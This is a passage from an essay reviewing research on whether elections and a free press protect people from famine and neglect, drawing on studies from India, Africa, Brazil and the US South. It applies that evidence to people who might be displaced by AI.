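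These effects are small compared with the losses. The average state grew about 218 kilograms of grain per person and distributed about 20. A 10% fall in output meant about 22 kilograms less grain per person, and a 2.28% rise in distribution replaced less than half a kilogram of that. The extra grain may have gone to the hungriest people through the ration shops, and private trade and other relief would have made up more of the gap. The study is evidence that votes and newspapers make governments respond more, but it doesn't show that they make governments replace what people have lost.

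Newspapers and relief could also have grown together for some other reason, such as better schooling. Besley and Burgess respond that newspapers in local languages made a difference but those in English and Hindi did not, although better schooling should have raised the circulation of all of them. Their result was nearly the same when they used only harvest changes caused by extreme rainfall. It also held when they predicted circulation from who owned the newspapers, since papers owned by political parties sold fewer copies. The finding about local languages is the most convincing, because those papers were the most likely to report a failed harvest nearby and to reach the people it hurt. The ownership test is weaker, since party ownership of the press may be linked to other features of a state's politics.

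Besley and Burgess found no sign that Indian states gave more help as they grew richer. This suggests that wealth alone may not make governments generous, although even the richest state was still very poor in those years.

### When doing nothing wins votes

*Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) argues that some elected governments can ignore a famine without losing power, which Sen assumed none could do. Relief leaves people who are not starving worse off. Buying grain raises food prices for everyone else, allowing imports lowers farmers' incomes, and paying for public works raises taxes or debt. A government that wants to stay in power compares the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing.

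In a hypothetical country with 100 voters, famine threatens five. Ten others care enough about them to vote against a government that lets them starve, but helping would raise food prices and turn 20 voters against the government. It would lose 15 votes by doing nothing and 20 by helping, so it does nothing. If famine threatens 30 voters and 20 more care about them, the government would lose 50 votes by doing nothing, so it helps. With free grain from abroad, the government could help without raising food prices, so it would help even if famine threatened only five voters.

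Dictators face the same choice but have to please different people. Plümper and Neumayer draw on the theory of the winning coalition, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Suppose a ruler has $1 million to spend on staying in power. That is enough to give $10,000 each to 100 officers and officials, but only $1 each to a million voters. If the same money could pay for a public good worth $3 to everyone in the country, a dictator who needs the officers and officials would do better with gifts, while a democrat who needs the voters would do better with the public good, even if both were equally selfish.

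A dictator relies on the support of a small elite. In a famine, he compensates the few members of that elite whose farms or businesses have suffered and leaves other people to starve. A democratic government that decides to act has too many voters to compensate one by one, so it sends food to the whole affected region. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler would need fewer supporters, and public goods such as this food aid would become a worse way to win support.

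### Famines in 130 countries

Plümper and Neumayer tested their theory on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. They found 35 cases of famine with recorded deaths, nine of them in democracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so deadly famines were not much rarer in democracies than one would expect by chance.

The democratic cases averaged about 43,000 deaths and the autocratic ones about 82,000. But this gap depends on a single famine, in Bangladesh in 1974, which accounts for 1.5 million of the roughly 2.1 million deaths under autocracy. Without it, the autocratic average would fall to about 25,000, below the democratic one. The democratic average also depends heavily on one famine, in Sudan in 1988, which accounts for 250,000 of the roughly 387,000 deaths in democracies.

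The statistical model gives better evidence because it controls for income, population, civil war, rainfall, food aid and the share of people affected. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about 54% fewer deaths. Food aid also saved more lives in democracies. When famine affected 16% of the population, every additional 10,000 tonnes of grain was associated with about 26% fewer deaths in a democracy and 6% fewer in an autocracy.

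Famine death counts are inaccurate, so Plümper and Neumayer repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time changing some of the counts by up to half. The estimated effect of one point of political rights stayed between 48% and 59%. When they used another common index of democracy, the direct effect was weaker, and in a simpler version of the model it was no longer statistically clear. The difference in how well governments used food aid remained in every version.

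Income also had a strong effect. In the main model, an extra $126 per person was associated with about the same fall in deaths as one more point of political rights. This need not contradict the Indian result, because the two studies make different comparisons. Besley and Burgess followed states as they grew richer, while Plümper and Neumayer compared countries with very different incomes. Richer countries also have better roads, hospitals and officials, so the effect may come from their ability to deliver help as much as from their willingness to pay for it.

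### Bihar and North Korea

Sen credited democracy with stopping a drought in the Indian state of Bihar from becoming a famine in 1966 and 1967, but many people there still went hungry. Nine of the state's 17 districts harvested less than half of their normal crop. Surveys cited by Myhrvold-Hanssen found that labourers in the worst areas were eating 1,210 calories a day, while farmers who owned land ate 1,840. Plümper and Neumayer estimate from registered deaths that between 50,000 and 175,000 more people died than usual, in a population of about 50 million. Some demographers think the data are too poor to show whether there was a large rise in deaths.

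Politics delayed the response. The same party ran both the state and the country, but national ministers thought little of Bihar's government and at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost anyway, and the new government declared one on 20 April 1967. Voters did punish the failure and policy did change, as Sen would expect, but only after people had gone hungry for months.

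Other Indians could have shared more of their food. The government had banned trade in grain between states, and in August 1967 rice cost more than three times as much in Bihar as in prosperous Punjab. Lifting the ban would have lowered prices in Bihar and raised them for consumers in Punjab, the kind of choice Plümper and Neumayer expect governments to avoid. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it had requested, and most of it came from the United States.

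North Korea's famine began in 1995 after floods, droughts and years of bad farm management. Estimates of the death toll range from 600,000 to 3.5 million in a population of 22 million. Even the lowest figure is nearly 3% of the population, compared with at most 0.35% in Bihar. Foreign donors sent about 4 million tonnes of food in the decade to 2005, far more per person than Bihar received. Much of it went to officials and soldiers, and the government cut off whole regions it did not need in order to stay in power. Several aid agencies left because they could not see where the food went.

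The two cases differ in far more than elections, since North Korea was isolated, heavily armed and much more repressive than most dictatorships. It is also missing from Plümper and Neumayer's statistics for lack of data. But it matters for the argument about AI because it shows that making food free to a government does not ensure that it reaches people whose support the government does not need. Those in charge may prefer to spend the resources on someone else.

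### Malawi and Niger

Two African famines are harder for Sen to explain. One was in Malawi, which had held competitive elections since 1994 and where 94% of voters turned out in 1999. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, judges that the country's press was freer than most in southern Africa. Floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by about 30%, and the price of maize more than quadrupled. By 2002, people were eating sawdust and wild roots.

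*Famine in Malawi* (Menon, 2008) puts the deaths between January and April 2002 at 500 to 1,000. Researchers who asked villagers about deaths from hunger and scaled up the answers estimated 46,000 to 85,000. Rubin puts the toll in the thousands, enough to call it a famine but far fewer than died in the Bengal famine.

The famine scholar Alex de Waal had already argued that elections are not enough and that people need an "anti-famine contract", a right to relief that a popular movement has won and that voters can enforce. Rubin thinks that Malawi had something close to one. Its constitution makes the state responsible for equal access to food. Ministers asked donors for help in August 2001, and a former deputy agriculture minister worried openly about losing the next election if the government handled the crisis badly. In Menon's less favourable account, officials and donors were slow to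 believe reports from churches and campaigners until February 2002.

In Rubin's account, Malawi's government had a motive to act but lacked the means. Donors supplied more than 40% of its budget. They had advised it to sell part of its grain reserve, but officials and well-connected traders sold all of it. Donors who suspected corruption then withheld money during the crisis. Ten years earlier, under the dictator Hastings Banda, the country had avoided famine despite a worse harvest.

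| | 1992 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Dictatorship | Elected |
| Fall in maize harvest | About 60% | About 30% |
| Maize imports (tonnes) | 347,000 | 10,000 |
| Cereal food aid (tonnes) | 234,000 | 48,000 |
| Famine | No | Yes |

Foreign donors often feed people who can't vote on what they do, but when donors failed to feed people in Malawi, nobody there could vote them out. The case shows that voters can control a government without controlling the resources it depends on. Voters in a country whose revenue came from a few AI companies based abroad could be in a similar position.

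Niger's famine of 2005 is a clearer failure of an elected government. The president, Mamadou Tandja, insisted that the people of Niger looked well fed. Rubin estimates that between 13,000 and 48,000 more people died than usual, although the estimate extrapolates from surveys in the worst areas. Food was available, but grain prices had more than doubled and the price of livestock had collapsed, so herders and poor farmers could not afford to eat. Sen's theory of hunger describes this kind of famine, but his theory of democracy predicts that it should not happen in a country like Niger.

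The warnings had been clear since 2004, according to ODI, a British research institute. But the government and UN agencies avoided handing out free food until very late, partly because they feared it would disrupt markets and make people dependent on aid. They sold grain at subsidised prices, which did little for people with no money. People displaced by AI could meet the same objections, since opponents of welfare also warn about dependency.

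Not everyone accepts that Niger had a famine. American officials called it a very severe but local food crisis. About 40% of Niger's children are malnourished even in good years, so donors could easily mistake the early signs of the crisis for normal hunger. Chronic deprivation can weaken democracy's protection against famine by hiding the rise in hunger that would otherwise alarm the public.

### Famine and censorship

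The largest famines have mostly happened where governments silence their critics. De Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) compares famines since 1900 with a measure of freedom of expression that runs from 0 to 1. In seven countries that famine researchers have often studied, only one famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed 100,000 people or more, the 1988 famine in southern Sudan. In the wider set of famines, very few struck countries with more freedom of expression than their regional average.

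In most of the exceptions, the government either was too weak to act, as in Malawi or Somalia, or was targeting a minority, as de Waal argues Ethiopia did in Tigray and Israel did in Gaza. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in 1988, but southerners had few seats in parliament and the newspapers largely ignored them. A free press helps people only if journalists write about them and other voters care.

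The press can have some effect without democracy. Nigeria was hardly pluralistic during the famine of 1973 and 1974, but Myhrvold-Hanssen thinks its fairly free newspapers were crucial in getting help to the drought-stricken north. People displaced by AI who lost the vote might therefore keep some protection if journalists could still report on them.

De Waal concludes that most big famines "strike in the dark", but this is only a correlation. Governments that censor the press are also more likely to be poor and to fight civil wars, both of which cause famine. A list of famines also leaves out the droughts that governments handled well, so it cannot show how often a free press prevented famine. Besley and Burgess's study partly fills that gap because it covers both good and bad harvests. It also compares states under the same national constitution.

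### How much of Sen's claim survives

Sen's absolute claim is too strong, because large numbers of people died of hunger under elected governments in Bihar, southern Sudan, Malawi and Niger. A defender can reply that these were not real famines or not functioning democracies. But if a democracy stops counting as functioning whenever it lets people starve, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict whether a democracy will prevent famine.

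There is good support for the weaker claim that elections and a free press make it much less likely that hunger will kill hundreds of thousands of people. Of the democracies discussed here, only Sudan clearly had a death toll that high, though Bihar may have too. The evidence comes from Indian states, cross-country statistics and individual famines, and each source has different weaknesses, so the same error is unlikely to explain all of it. It supports step 3 of the pessimistic argument, since people without political voice do seem more likely to starve. By the same reasoning, displaced people who kept effective votes would have real protection even after employers stopped needing them.

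Their protection would depend on their numbers. If AI displaced half the electorate, no party could win by ignoring them. If it displaced 5%, mostly in a few towns, other voters might prefer lower taxes to supporting them, as in Plümper and Neumayer's theory. The first people to lose their work could therefore have less protection than those who lose it later, unless workers who still have jobs expect to be next.

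Famine relief is also small compared with the support displaced people would need. It lasts for a season or two and often costs little, which is why Sen could call famines easy to prevent. Supporting people who will never work again would require taxes every year, and the people paying them could vote against that support.

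## What happened when groups gained the vote

Four reforms help show whether votes can win lasting support, such as schools and health care, as well as famine relief. American women gained the vote state by state between 1869 and 1920, and Congress removed barriers to non-white voters in 1965 and 1975. In the 1990s, Brazil introduced voting machines that let millions of poorly educated people cast valid votes.

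None of these reforms directly changed how much employers needed the new voters' work. If governments soon began to spend more on these people, their votes are a more likely reason than their economic leverage.

### Women's suffrage and child deaths

In American cities in 1900, about one child in five died before age five. Scientists had recently shown that bacteria cause many childhood diseases, and parents could prevent some of these by boiling milk and washing their hands. Many parents did not know this, and doctors had no antibiotics.

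American women won the vote at different times in different states. Wyoming gave it to them in 1869 and Washington state in 1910, and another 24 states followed by 1919. The Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920, including 12 states that had not supported the change. In *Women’s Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used these dates to look at whether child deaths in each state changed suddenly when women gained the vote, allowing for the state's existing trend and for changes that affected all states in the same year.

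Legislators changed how they voted soon after each law, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Health departments spent the money on large door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The entire decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that hygiene helps prevent. This pattern is the study's most convincing evidence, because higher incomes or better hospitals would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

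Women's suffrage and better public health could share a hidden cause, such as a strong reform movement, but it would have to appear in each state at about the same time as the vote. Moehling and Thomasson (2020), in *Votes For Women*, reviewed the theories of why American women won the vote and found that no single one explains it. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, found no link between the date of a state's suffrage law and its earlier population trends, school policies or other progressive laws.

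Politicians responded to women's suffrage without having to be voted out. Kose and colleagues found that senators elected after suffrage supported more progressive bills, while those already in office opposed fewer of them and abstained more often. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for clinics, nurses and classes for mothers. The House approved it by 279 votes to 39, although its only woman member voted against it. Many congressmen feared that women would vote as a bloc and punish anyone who opposed the bill.

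American women at first voted at much lower rates than men and divided between the parties in much the same way, according to *A Century of the American Woman Voter* (Cascio and Shenhav, 2020). Congress ended the Sheppard-Towner programme in 1929, and Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that women lost some of their other early gains. Doctors had campaigned against the programme, so its end does not prove that politicians had stopped worrying about women's votes. But the episode suggests that a large group can lose influence if its members vote on other issues. Displaced people could have the same problem, because they would include supporters of every party.

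In Europe, most studies have found that women's suffrage had a smaller effect on public spending than in the United States, and some have found no effect. American women had unusually well-organised clubs and lobbies by 1920, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the American figures show what an organised group can gain from the vote, but overstate what voters in general would gain.

### Schooling for children whose mothers could not vote

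Kose and colleagues followed the children of this period into adulthood, using census records from 1940, 1950 and 1960. They compared people who were 15 or younger when their state gave women the vote with people who were already older. The table shows how much schooling children gained if they lived under women's suffrage from birth to age 15.

| Group | Average years of school before suffrage | Extra years gained |
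|---|---|---|
| Black children | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| White children in the South | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| White children in the Northeast and West | 9.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

City records suggest that money was the main reason. School spending rose by an average of 13.9% within five years of suffrage, and by 23% in the South. Miller found no increase in state education spending, but states paid less than a fifth of the cost of local schools, so most of the change would not have appeared in state budgets.

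The gains for Black children are surprising because few of their mothers could vote. In the South, poll taxes, literacy tests and fear of violence kept most Black women from voting long after 1920. Kose and colleagues estimate that when local school spending in the South grew by 10%, spending on white schools grew by 10% and spending on Black schools by 5.2 to 6.3%. Officials apparently divided new money partly by fixed rules or habit. Black women's organisations also occasionally persuaded white women's groups to ask for money for Black children.

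People without a vote may gain from a public good that other voters demand, but they are likely to get a smaller share. Carruthers and Wanamaker, in *Municipal Housekeeping*, attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage. White schools gained so much more than Black ones that the reform widened the gap between them. Kose and colleagues found that extra schooling came with higher earnings for other groups but not for Black southerners, probably because their schools were poor and employers discriminated against them.

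### Voting machines in Brazil

Poor Brazilians already had the right to vote in the 1990s, but many could not fill in the ballot correctly. About 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. The ballot had only written instructions, and voters had to write the name or five-digit number of their candidate. In São Paulo in 1998, they had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and vote in four other contests. Many people left their ballots blank or filled them in wrongly, and officials threw those ballots out.

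The new machine had a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter typed a number, the screen showed the candidate's name, party and photograph, or a warning if no such candidate existed. Election officials introduced the machines to count votes faster, and the machines' head designer called the fall in invalid votes a surprise. When a government extends the vote under pressure, the same pressure might also win better services. Nobody had to force Brazil's government to make this change, so the reform is unusually good evidence of the vote's own effect.

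Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing municipalities just above and just below the cutoff for receiving voting machines. There were too few machines for the whole country in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. A town with 40,600 voters is much like one with 40,400, so any sudden difference at the cutoff is probably due to the machines. Fujiwara found that the machines did not change turnout but increased the number of valid votes by more than 10% of turnout. The increase was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained.

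State governments pay for much of the health care that poor Brazilians use, while richer people often go to private doctors. To see whether the new voters changed state spending, Fujiwara compared how quickly each state switched to machines. Suppose 70% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the cutoff and 30% in another:

| | Voters who switched between the 1994 and 1998 elections | Voters who switched between the 1998 and 2002 elections |
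|---|---|---|
| State with mostly large municipalities | 70% | 30% |
| State with mostly small municipalities | 30% | 70% |

If the machines increased health spending, spending should grow faster in the first state during the earlier period and in the second state during the later one. Fujiwara found this reversal in health spending, prenatal visits and birthweight. An economic boom in the more urban states could explain the earlier difference, but it could explain the later one only if it reversed at the same election.

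Making the ballots of about another tenth of Brazilian voters count raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers with little education, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, from an average of about 37%. The share of their babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by half a percentage point, from about 7.4%.

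No such change appeared among better-educated mothers or in spending by municipal governments, which held their elections on a different timetable. Brazil has only 27 states, counting its federal district, so the estimates depend on few comparisons. But the reversal and the lack of any effect where Fujiwara expected none make chance or a general improvement in health care an unlikely explanation.

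The Brazilian case is directly relevant to the risk that displaced people will keep the vote but it will stop making a difference. Poor Brazilians had the same legal rights before and after voting machines arrived, but they had been missing out on a good deal of health care because the earlier paper ballot was badly designed. No one seems to have intended the ballot to silence them.

### The Voting Rights Act of 1965

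Southern literacy tests deliberately excluded Black voters. Local officials judged the answers, so they could fail a Black applicant who read well and pass a white one who could not read. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended these tests in the South and required federal approval for changes to voting rules there. The average share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968 in southern states that had used the tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in those that had not.

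Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether state governments then sent more money to places where Black people lived. A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because counties with many Black residents were also poorer, and states might have helped them anyway. Cascio and Washington therefore used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences:

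*effect = (extra growth in money for counties with more Black residents, in states that had the tests) − (the same extra growth in states that did not)*

Suppose that in states with the tests, money per resident grows by 40% in a county that is 35% Black and by 33% in a county that is 25% Black, a gap of seven percentage points. If the gap between similar counties in the other states is two points, the estimated effect is five points. Subtracting the two points removes the effect of anything that would have favoured counties with larger Black shares across the whole South.

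After the Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests, counties in states that had used them received an estimated increase in state money per resident of about 5% for every ten percentage points of Black population over the next decade and a half. For the average county in those states, the gain was 12.4%. States supplied nearly 40% of local government revenue before the Act, so this was worth roughly 5% of a typical local budget. Nearly three quarters of state transfers went to education, and more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the counties that gained.

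Cascio and Washington also estimated that the elasticity of state transfers with respect to turnout was about one, meaning that a county whose turnout rose by 10% received about 10% more state money. This is some of the most direct evidence that politicians allocate money to people who can vote.

The South had no Black governors in this period and very few Black state legislators, so Black voters were mainly influencing white politicians who had previously ignored or opposed them. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, promised "segregation forever" in 1963. In 1971 he said the state belonged to Black and white people alike, and he was soon campaigning for Black votes. Wallace behaved like the opportunists in Besley and Burgess's model, who help people only when it improves their chances at the next election. Black voters did not need to be a majority, since a governor could pave roads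 in Black neighbourhoods and still please white voters elsewhere.

The study measures how states divided their money between counties, not whether total spending rose. A paper by Raheem Chaudhry (2025) compares different states and finds that revenue and spending fell in largely non-white counties covered by the Act. Both results could be true if white voters and officials responded by supporting smaller budgets. Black residents might then have received a larger share of a smaller total. But the two papers use different comparisons, and their findings may simply conflict.

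The Act also affected pay. Aneja and Avenancio-León found that Black workers' wages rose substantially after 1965 while white workers' wages fell modestly, which narrowed the gap. Only people with jobs could benefit from higher wages, so people displaced by AI would have to gain through public services and payments, as Brazilian mothers and southern schoolchildren did.

### Deaths after the 1975 extension

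In 1975 Congress extended the Voting Rights Act to places with large language minorities and low turnout. The new rules covered all of Texas, Arizona and Alaska and some counties in six other states. Many of these places had to print ballots in more than one language. In *Political Power and Mortality*, Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used every death certificate from 1970 to 1988 to examine what happened to death rates. They chose to study the extension because it took local officials by surprise and came after the big anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s, which had their own effects on health.

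The study compared 256 newly covered counties with 1,862 that the Act had never covered. Its method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison counties whose death rates had moved in parallel with the covered counties' rates before the reform. The table shows how death rates in covered counties changed relative to the comparison counties.

| Age | Non-white people | White people |
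|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 13% lower | 6% lower |
| 5 to 19 | 6% lower | 5% higher, not statistically clear |
| 20 to 49 | 8% lower | 2% higher, not statistically clear |
| Women of 50 and over | 5% lower | 4% higher |
| Men of 50 and over | 3% higher, weak evidence | 3% higher |

Death rates were falling across the country, so "higher" generally means that they fell more slowly than they otherwise would have. The difference is still large, at about 98 extra deaths a year per 100,000 white people aged 50 and over.

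The improvement among young children and most non-white groups fits what happened after the other three reforms. Public spending per person rose by about 12% in covered counties with larger non-white populations, and non-white families' incomes rose by about $4,000. White people's deaths are harder to explain because their incomes rose too, by about $2,000 per family. Venkataramani and colleagues looked for signs that non-white patients had taken up scarce hospital places and found only mixed evidence.

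They propose that many white people feared losing status relative to other groups, and that the stress damaged their health. They also propose that some retaliated against non-white men, which would explain why older non-white men did worse while older women did better.

The timing is consistent with this, because death rates among white adults rose in 1976, the first full year of the new rules, while public budgets could hardly have changed before 1978. Heart disease and strokes, which doctors associate with stress, accounted for most of the extra deaths. The increase among older white people was more than three times as large in counties where fewer white adults had finished high school. Venkataramani and colleagues had expected less educated people to feel more threatened. Deaths among older non-white men rose only in these counties.

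In surveys, white people in covered states became more likely to say that the position of Black Americans had changed a lot, and more of them identified as Republicans. But neither change was statistically significant in a stricter test that accounted for the small number of states. The survey question was about Black Americans, whereas the 1975 extension was mainly for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. Nobody measured stress or retaliation directly.

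The death figures have weaknesses too. Most of the covered counties were in Texas and Arizona, so anything else that happened there in the late 1970s could distort the result. When Venkataramani and colleagues adjusted for the oil boom, the increases among younger white people became statistically unclear. Death certificates did not record Hispanic ethnicity, so some people who gained from the law may be counted as white. When the researchers gave populous counties more weight, the effects shrank, and the estimated increase among white children became a decrease.

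The fall in deaths among non-white children is the best-supported finding, since it is large and consistent with evidence from other reforms. The status-threat explanation is plausible but much less well supported. If it is right, losing status could shorten the lives of people displaced by AI, which would be a material harm even if their incomes held up.

The evidence that the Voting Rights Act caused a political backlash is firmer. White voters mobilised and moved towards the Republicans, and over time the areas the Act covered imprisoned more Black people. Opponents kept up the pressure until 2013, when the Supreme Court ended federal approval of voting changes in *Shelby County v. Holder*. The backlash did not undo all the gains from the vote, since political violence against Black people fell after the original Act. But it came while white people's incomes were rising, so voters with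 secure incomes might also resist support for displaced people, even if it cost them little.

### Why losing the vote may not reverse these gains

Step 3 of the pessimistic argument concerns people who lose their political voice, but all four reforms gave people more of it. In Besley and Burgess's model, halving turnout exactly reverses the effect of doubling it. In reality, past events influence how governments and families act, so losing political voice may not have an equal and opposite effect to gaining it.

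Some gains last without the votes that produced them. Parents who had learned to boil milk presumably kept doing so after the Sheppard-Towner programme ended, and nobody could take back an adult's extra year of school. Clinics and schools also employ people who will defend their budgets. So a group that lost the vote might lose less than it had gained, at least for a generation.

But governments take the vote away under different circumstances. Brazilian officials wanted to count ballots faster, and Wallace wanted to win elections. A government that removes people's votes often does so because it plans to take something else from them or fears what they will demand. It may also silence newspapers and courts that could have protected them. The whole change of regime would then reduce their welfare, and an estimate based on the effect of votes alone would understate the loss.

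The size of the group that loses its voice also matters. Each reform added new voters to an electorate that politicians already had to please. Black children in the South gained from white women's votes because they shared some school budgets with white children. A minority who lost their political voice might likewise benefit from services that other voters wanted for themselves, but if most adults lost theirs at once, too few other voters might remain to keep those services going.

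These groups also had economic leverage throughout, and would have kept it even if they had lost the vote again. People displaced by AI would already have lost that leverage, so losing the vote could hurt them more than winning it helped these groups.

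## What happened when groups lost the vote

Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War and lost it again within about 40 years. Their case is the closest historical test of step 3, the claim that people who lose their political voice also lose provision. Researchers can measure the effect of losing the vote directly instead of inferring it from reforms that extended the vote. But Black workers kept some economic leverage because southern landowners still wanted their labor.

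### How southern states removed Black votes

Black southerners voted in large numbers while they could. In 1876 turnout among eligible Black men was 75% in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina, according to Naidu. Black members held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature in 1868. Republican governments that relied on Black votes taxed property to pay for public schools, which southern states had not accepted as their responsibility before.

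Federal troops protected Black voters in the South until the army withdrew during the 1870s. *Disenfranchisement* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2024) describes how the Democrats, then the party of the white southern elite, removed Black votes in two stages after that.

Until the early 1890s, southern Democrats mainly manipulated elections. Besides using violence and fraud, officials placed polling stations far from Black communities, or moved them at the last minute and told only white voters. Mississippi packed most of its heavily Black communities into one district 300 miles long and 20 miles wide. Some states made people put separate ballots for up to eight offices into the correct boxes, and one mistake invalidated them all. Others took party symbols off the ballot and stopped anyone from helping a voter who could not read. Most observers believed that southern Democrats intended to exclude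 poor voters this way, whereas Brazil's paper ballots later did so by accident.

From about 1890 to 1910 the states added poll taxes and literacy tests. A poll tax was never more than $2, but voters often had to pay it six to nine months before the election, and some states also charged it for every earlier year of residence. Few sharecroppers had that much cash. These measures usually required changes to state constitutions, which took more votes than ordinary laws. Jones and colleagues argue that Democrats could not have won those votes while Black men still voted freely.

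In counties with large Black populations, turnout fell from about 60% in the 1870s to around 10% by 1912. Jones and colleagues estimate that a state's first restrictive law of any kind reduced Black turnout by 16 to 22 percentage points. Ballot laws had a larger effect than poll taxes and literacy tests, partly because most states passed them earlier, when more Black men were still voting. Few records give turnout by race, so these estimates come from comparing counties with larger and smaller Black populations. Registration rolls show the result more directly. Louisiana had 130,000 Black registered voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on voting rights.

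Black southerners lost the vote even though the region's farms depended on their work, so economic leverage is not enough to protect political voice. Employers' need for cheap labour may even have given them a reason to take the vote away. The loss of federal protection probably mattered more. Congress rejected a bill in 1890 that would have increased federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 it repealed older laws that let federal officials prosecute people who interfered with Black voters.

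### Neighbouring counties with different voting laws

Naidu used census records from 1870 to 1920 to compare counties on opposite sides of state borders and measure the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests. The table shows the estimated effect of each additional law. Most southern states eventually had both laws, and the effects appear mainly in those states.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of each law |
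|---|---|
| Turnout in presidential elections | 8 to 12% lower |
| Turnout in elections for governor | 20 to 22% lower |
| Teachers per child, Black schools | 10 to 23% lower |
| Teachers per child, white schools | No statistically clear change |
| Farm value per acre | About 3.5% higher |
| Black population | 3 to 4% lower |
| White population | At most 1% higher |

Counties with neither law had only about six Black teachers for every 1,000 Black children of school age, so the cuts hit schools that were already short of teachers. The size of the estimated cut depends on how Naidu measures the ratio of teachers to children.

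Land became more valuable even though farms produced little more per acre. This suggests owners gained mainly from lower costs, such as lower taxes.

Several checks support these results. Turnout in the paired counties had not been diverging before the voting laws passed, and it fell in the counties with the new laws as soon as they took effect. Naidu also paired border counties with neighbours in the same state, which had the same voting laws, and found no significant differences. The effects stayed about the same when Naidu used comparison counties further from the border, whereas they should have shrunk if the cause was Black families moving a few miles across the state line.

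Across all southern counties, the fall in Black teachers was at least as large as in the border counties, but the rise in land values was half as large and no longer statistically significant, and the fall in the Black share of the population disappeared. The harm to Black schools is therefore better established than the effects on land and migration.

These figures may also leave out much of the damage. Jones and colleagues point out that Black voters had lost most of their influence before poll taxes and literacy tests arrived, so a study of those laws alone would understate what Black southerners lost. One of Naidu's checks fits this. States that adopted a secret ballot, which made voting harder for people who could not read, had a much larger fall in Black teachers. When Naidu allowed for this, the estimated effect of poll taxes and literacy tests on Black schools shrank by about a third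 and was no longer statistically clear. But Naidu found no clear effect of the secret ballot on turnout, whereas Jones and colleagues found that ballot laws reduced it sharply. Both studies find that Black southerners lost political power, but they disagree about which laws were most responsible.

### What workers lost and landowners gained

Counting teachers misses other losses, such as those caused by unfair courts and labour laws that favoured employers. Naidu therefore uses a model to estimate the total loss, based on how many people left and how much land prices rose.

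The model describes a county with a fixed amount of land. Landowners hire workers, and a tax on the landowners' farm profits funds separate services for Black and white residents. Workers can move away. Politicians weigh each group's welfare by how likely its members are to vote.

1. Voting restrictions make it harder for Black citizens to vote, so politicians give their welfare less weight.
2. The government spends less on Black schools and cuts the tax on farm profits.
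3. Some Black workers leave because the county now has less to offer them.
4. Labour becomes scarcer, so wages rise for Black workers who stay. But the rise is worth less to them than the services they have lost.
5. Landowners save more in tax than they pay in extra wages, so the price of land rises.

Migration reveals the workers' loss if people leave a county for the same reasons they would leave after a pay cut. The formula is

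*loss as a percentage of income = percentage of Black residents who left / percentage who leave for each 1% fall in income*

Naidu found the lower number by following individual men from the 1870 census to the 1880 census. In border counties, each 1% fall in farm income led about 0.22% more Black men to move away. Each voting law reduced the Black population by 3.3 to 4.2%. Dividing that reduction by 0.22 gives a loss equivalent to 15 to 19% of annual income, or roughly $10 to $13 a year for the average Black worker, who earned about $66 in 1880. This estimate covers everything that made people leave, not only worse schools.

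Naidu calculates the landowners' gain from the rise in the price of land. In the model, this price rises until the smallest landowner is no better off than before, so the 3.5% rise equals the smallest landowner's extra profit. Larger landowners pay the same price per unit of land but profit more because they have more equipment and other capital. Naidu estimates from farm records that the average landowner had about 4.4 times as much capital as the smallest. The average landowner's extra profit was therefore about 15.6% of the price of land (4.4 × 3.5%, before rounding). Subtracting the 3.5% rise in price leaves a gain of about 12%.

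Workers lost at least 15% of their income every year, while landowners gained 12% of the value of their land once. Both figures are rough. If the average landowner had three times as much capital as the smallest, the gain would be 7%. Under other estimates of how readily workers moved, their loss was as high as 41% of income. The model also assumes that workers had somewhere better to go. As more states restricted voting, many people may have stayed because nearby counties were just as bad, in which case migration would understate their loss.

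Poor white people seem to have gained little. White schools did not get more teachers per child, and poll taxes stopped some poor white men from voting too. Most of the savings apparently went to landowners. People who keep their jobs in an AI economy might also gain little if displaced people lose the vote, especially if the savings go to the owners of AI companies.

The loss of the vote affected national policy for decades. Naidu cites research suggesting that southern members of Congress weakened many 1930s welfare programmes because landowners wanted to keep workers dependent on them.

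### How the threat of leaving protected workers

Black schools lost teachers but did not close. One reason was that officials knew Black families could still move. In 1910 J. W. Joyner, North Carolina's school superintendent, warned that attacks on Black schooling would drive away the best Black residents. He said that if large numbers left, it "would result in a complication of the labor problem". The economic historian Robert Margo found that the risk of losing workers led southern officials to provide some education for children whose parents could not vote.

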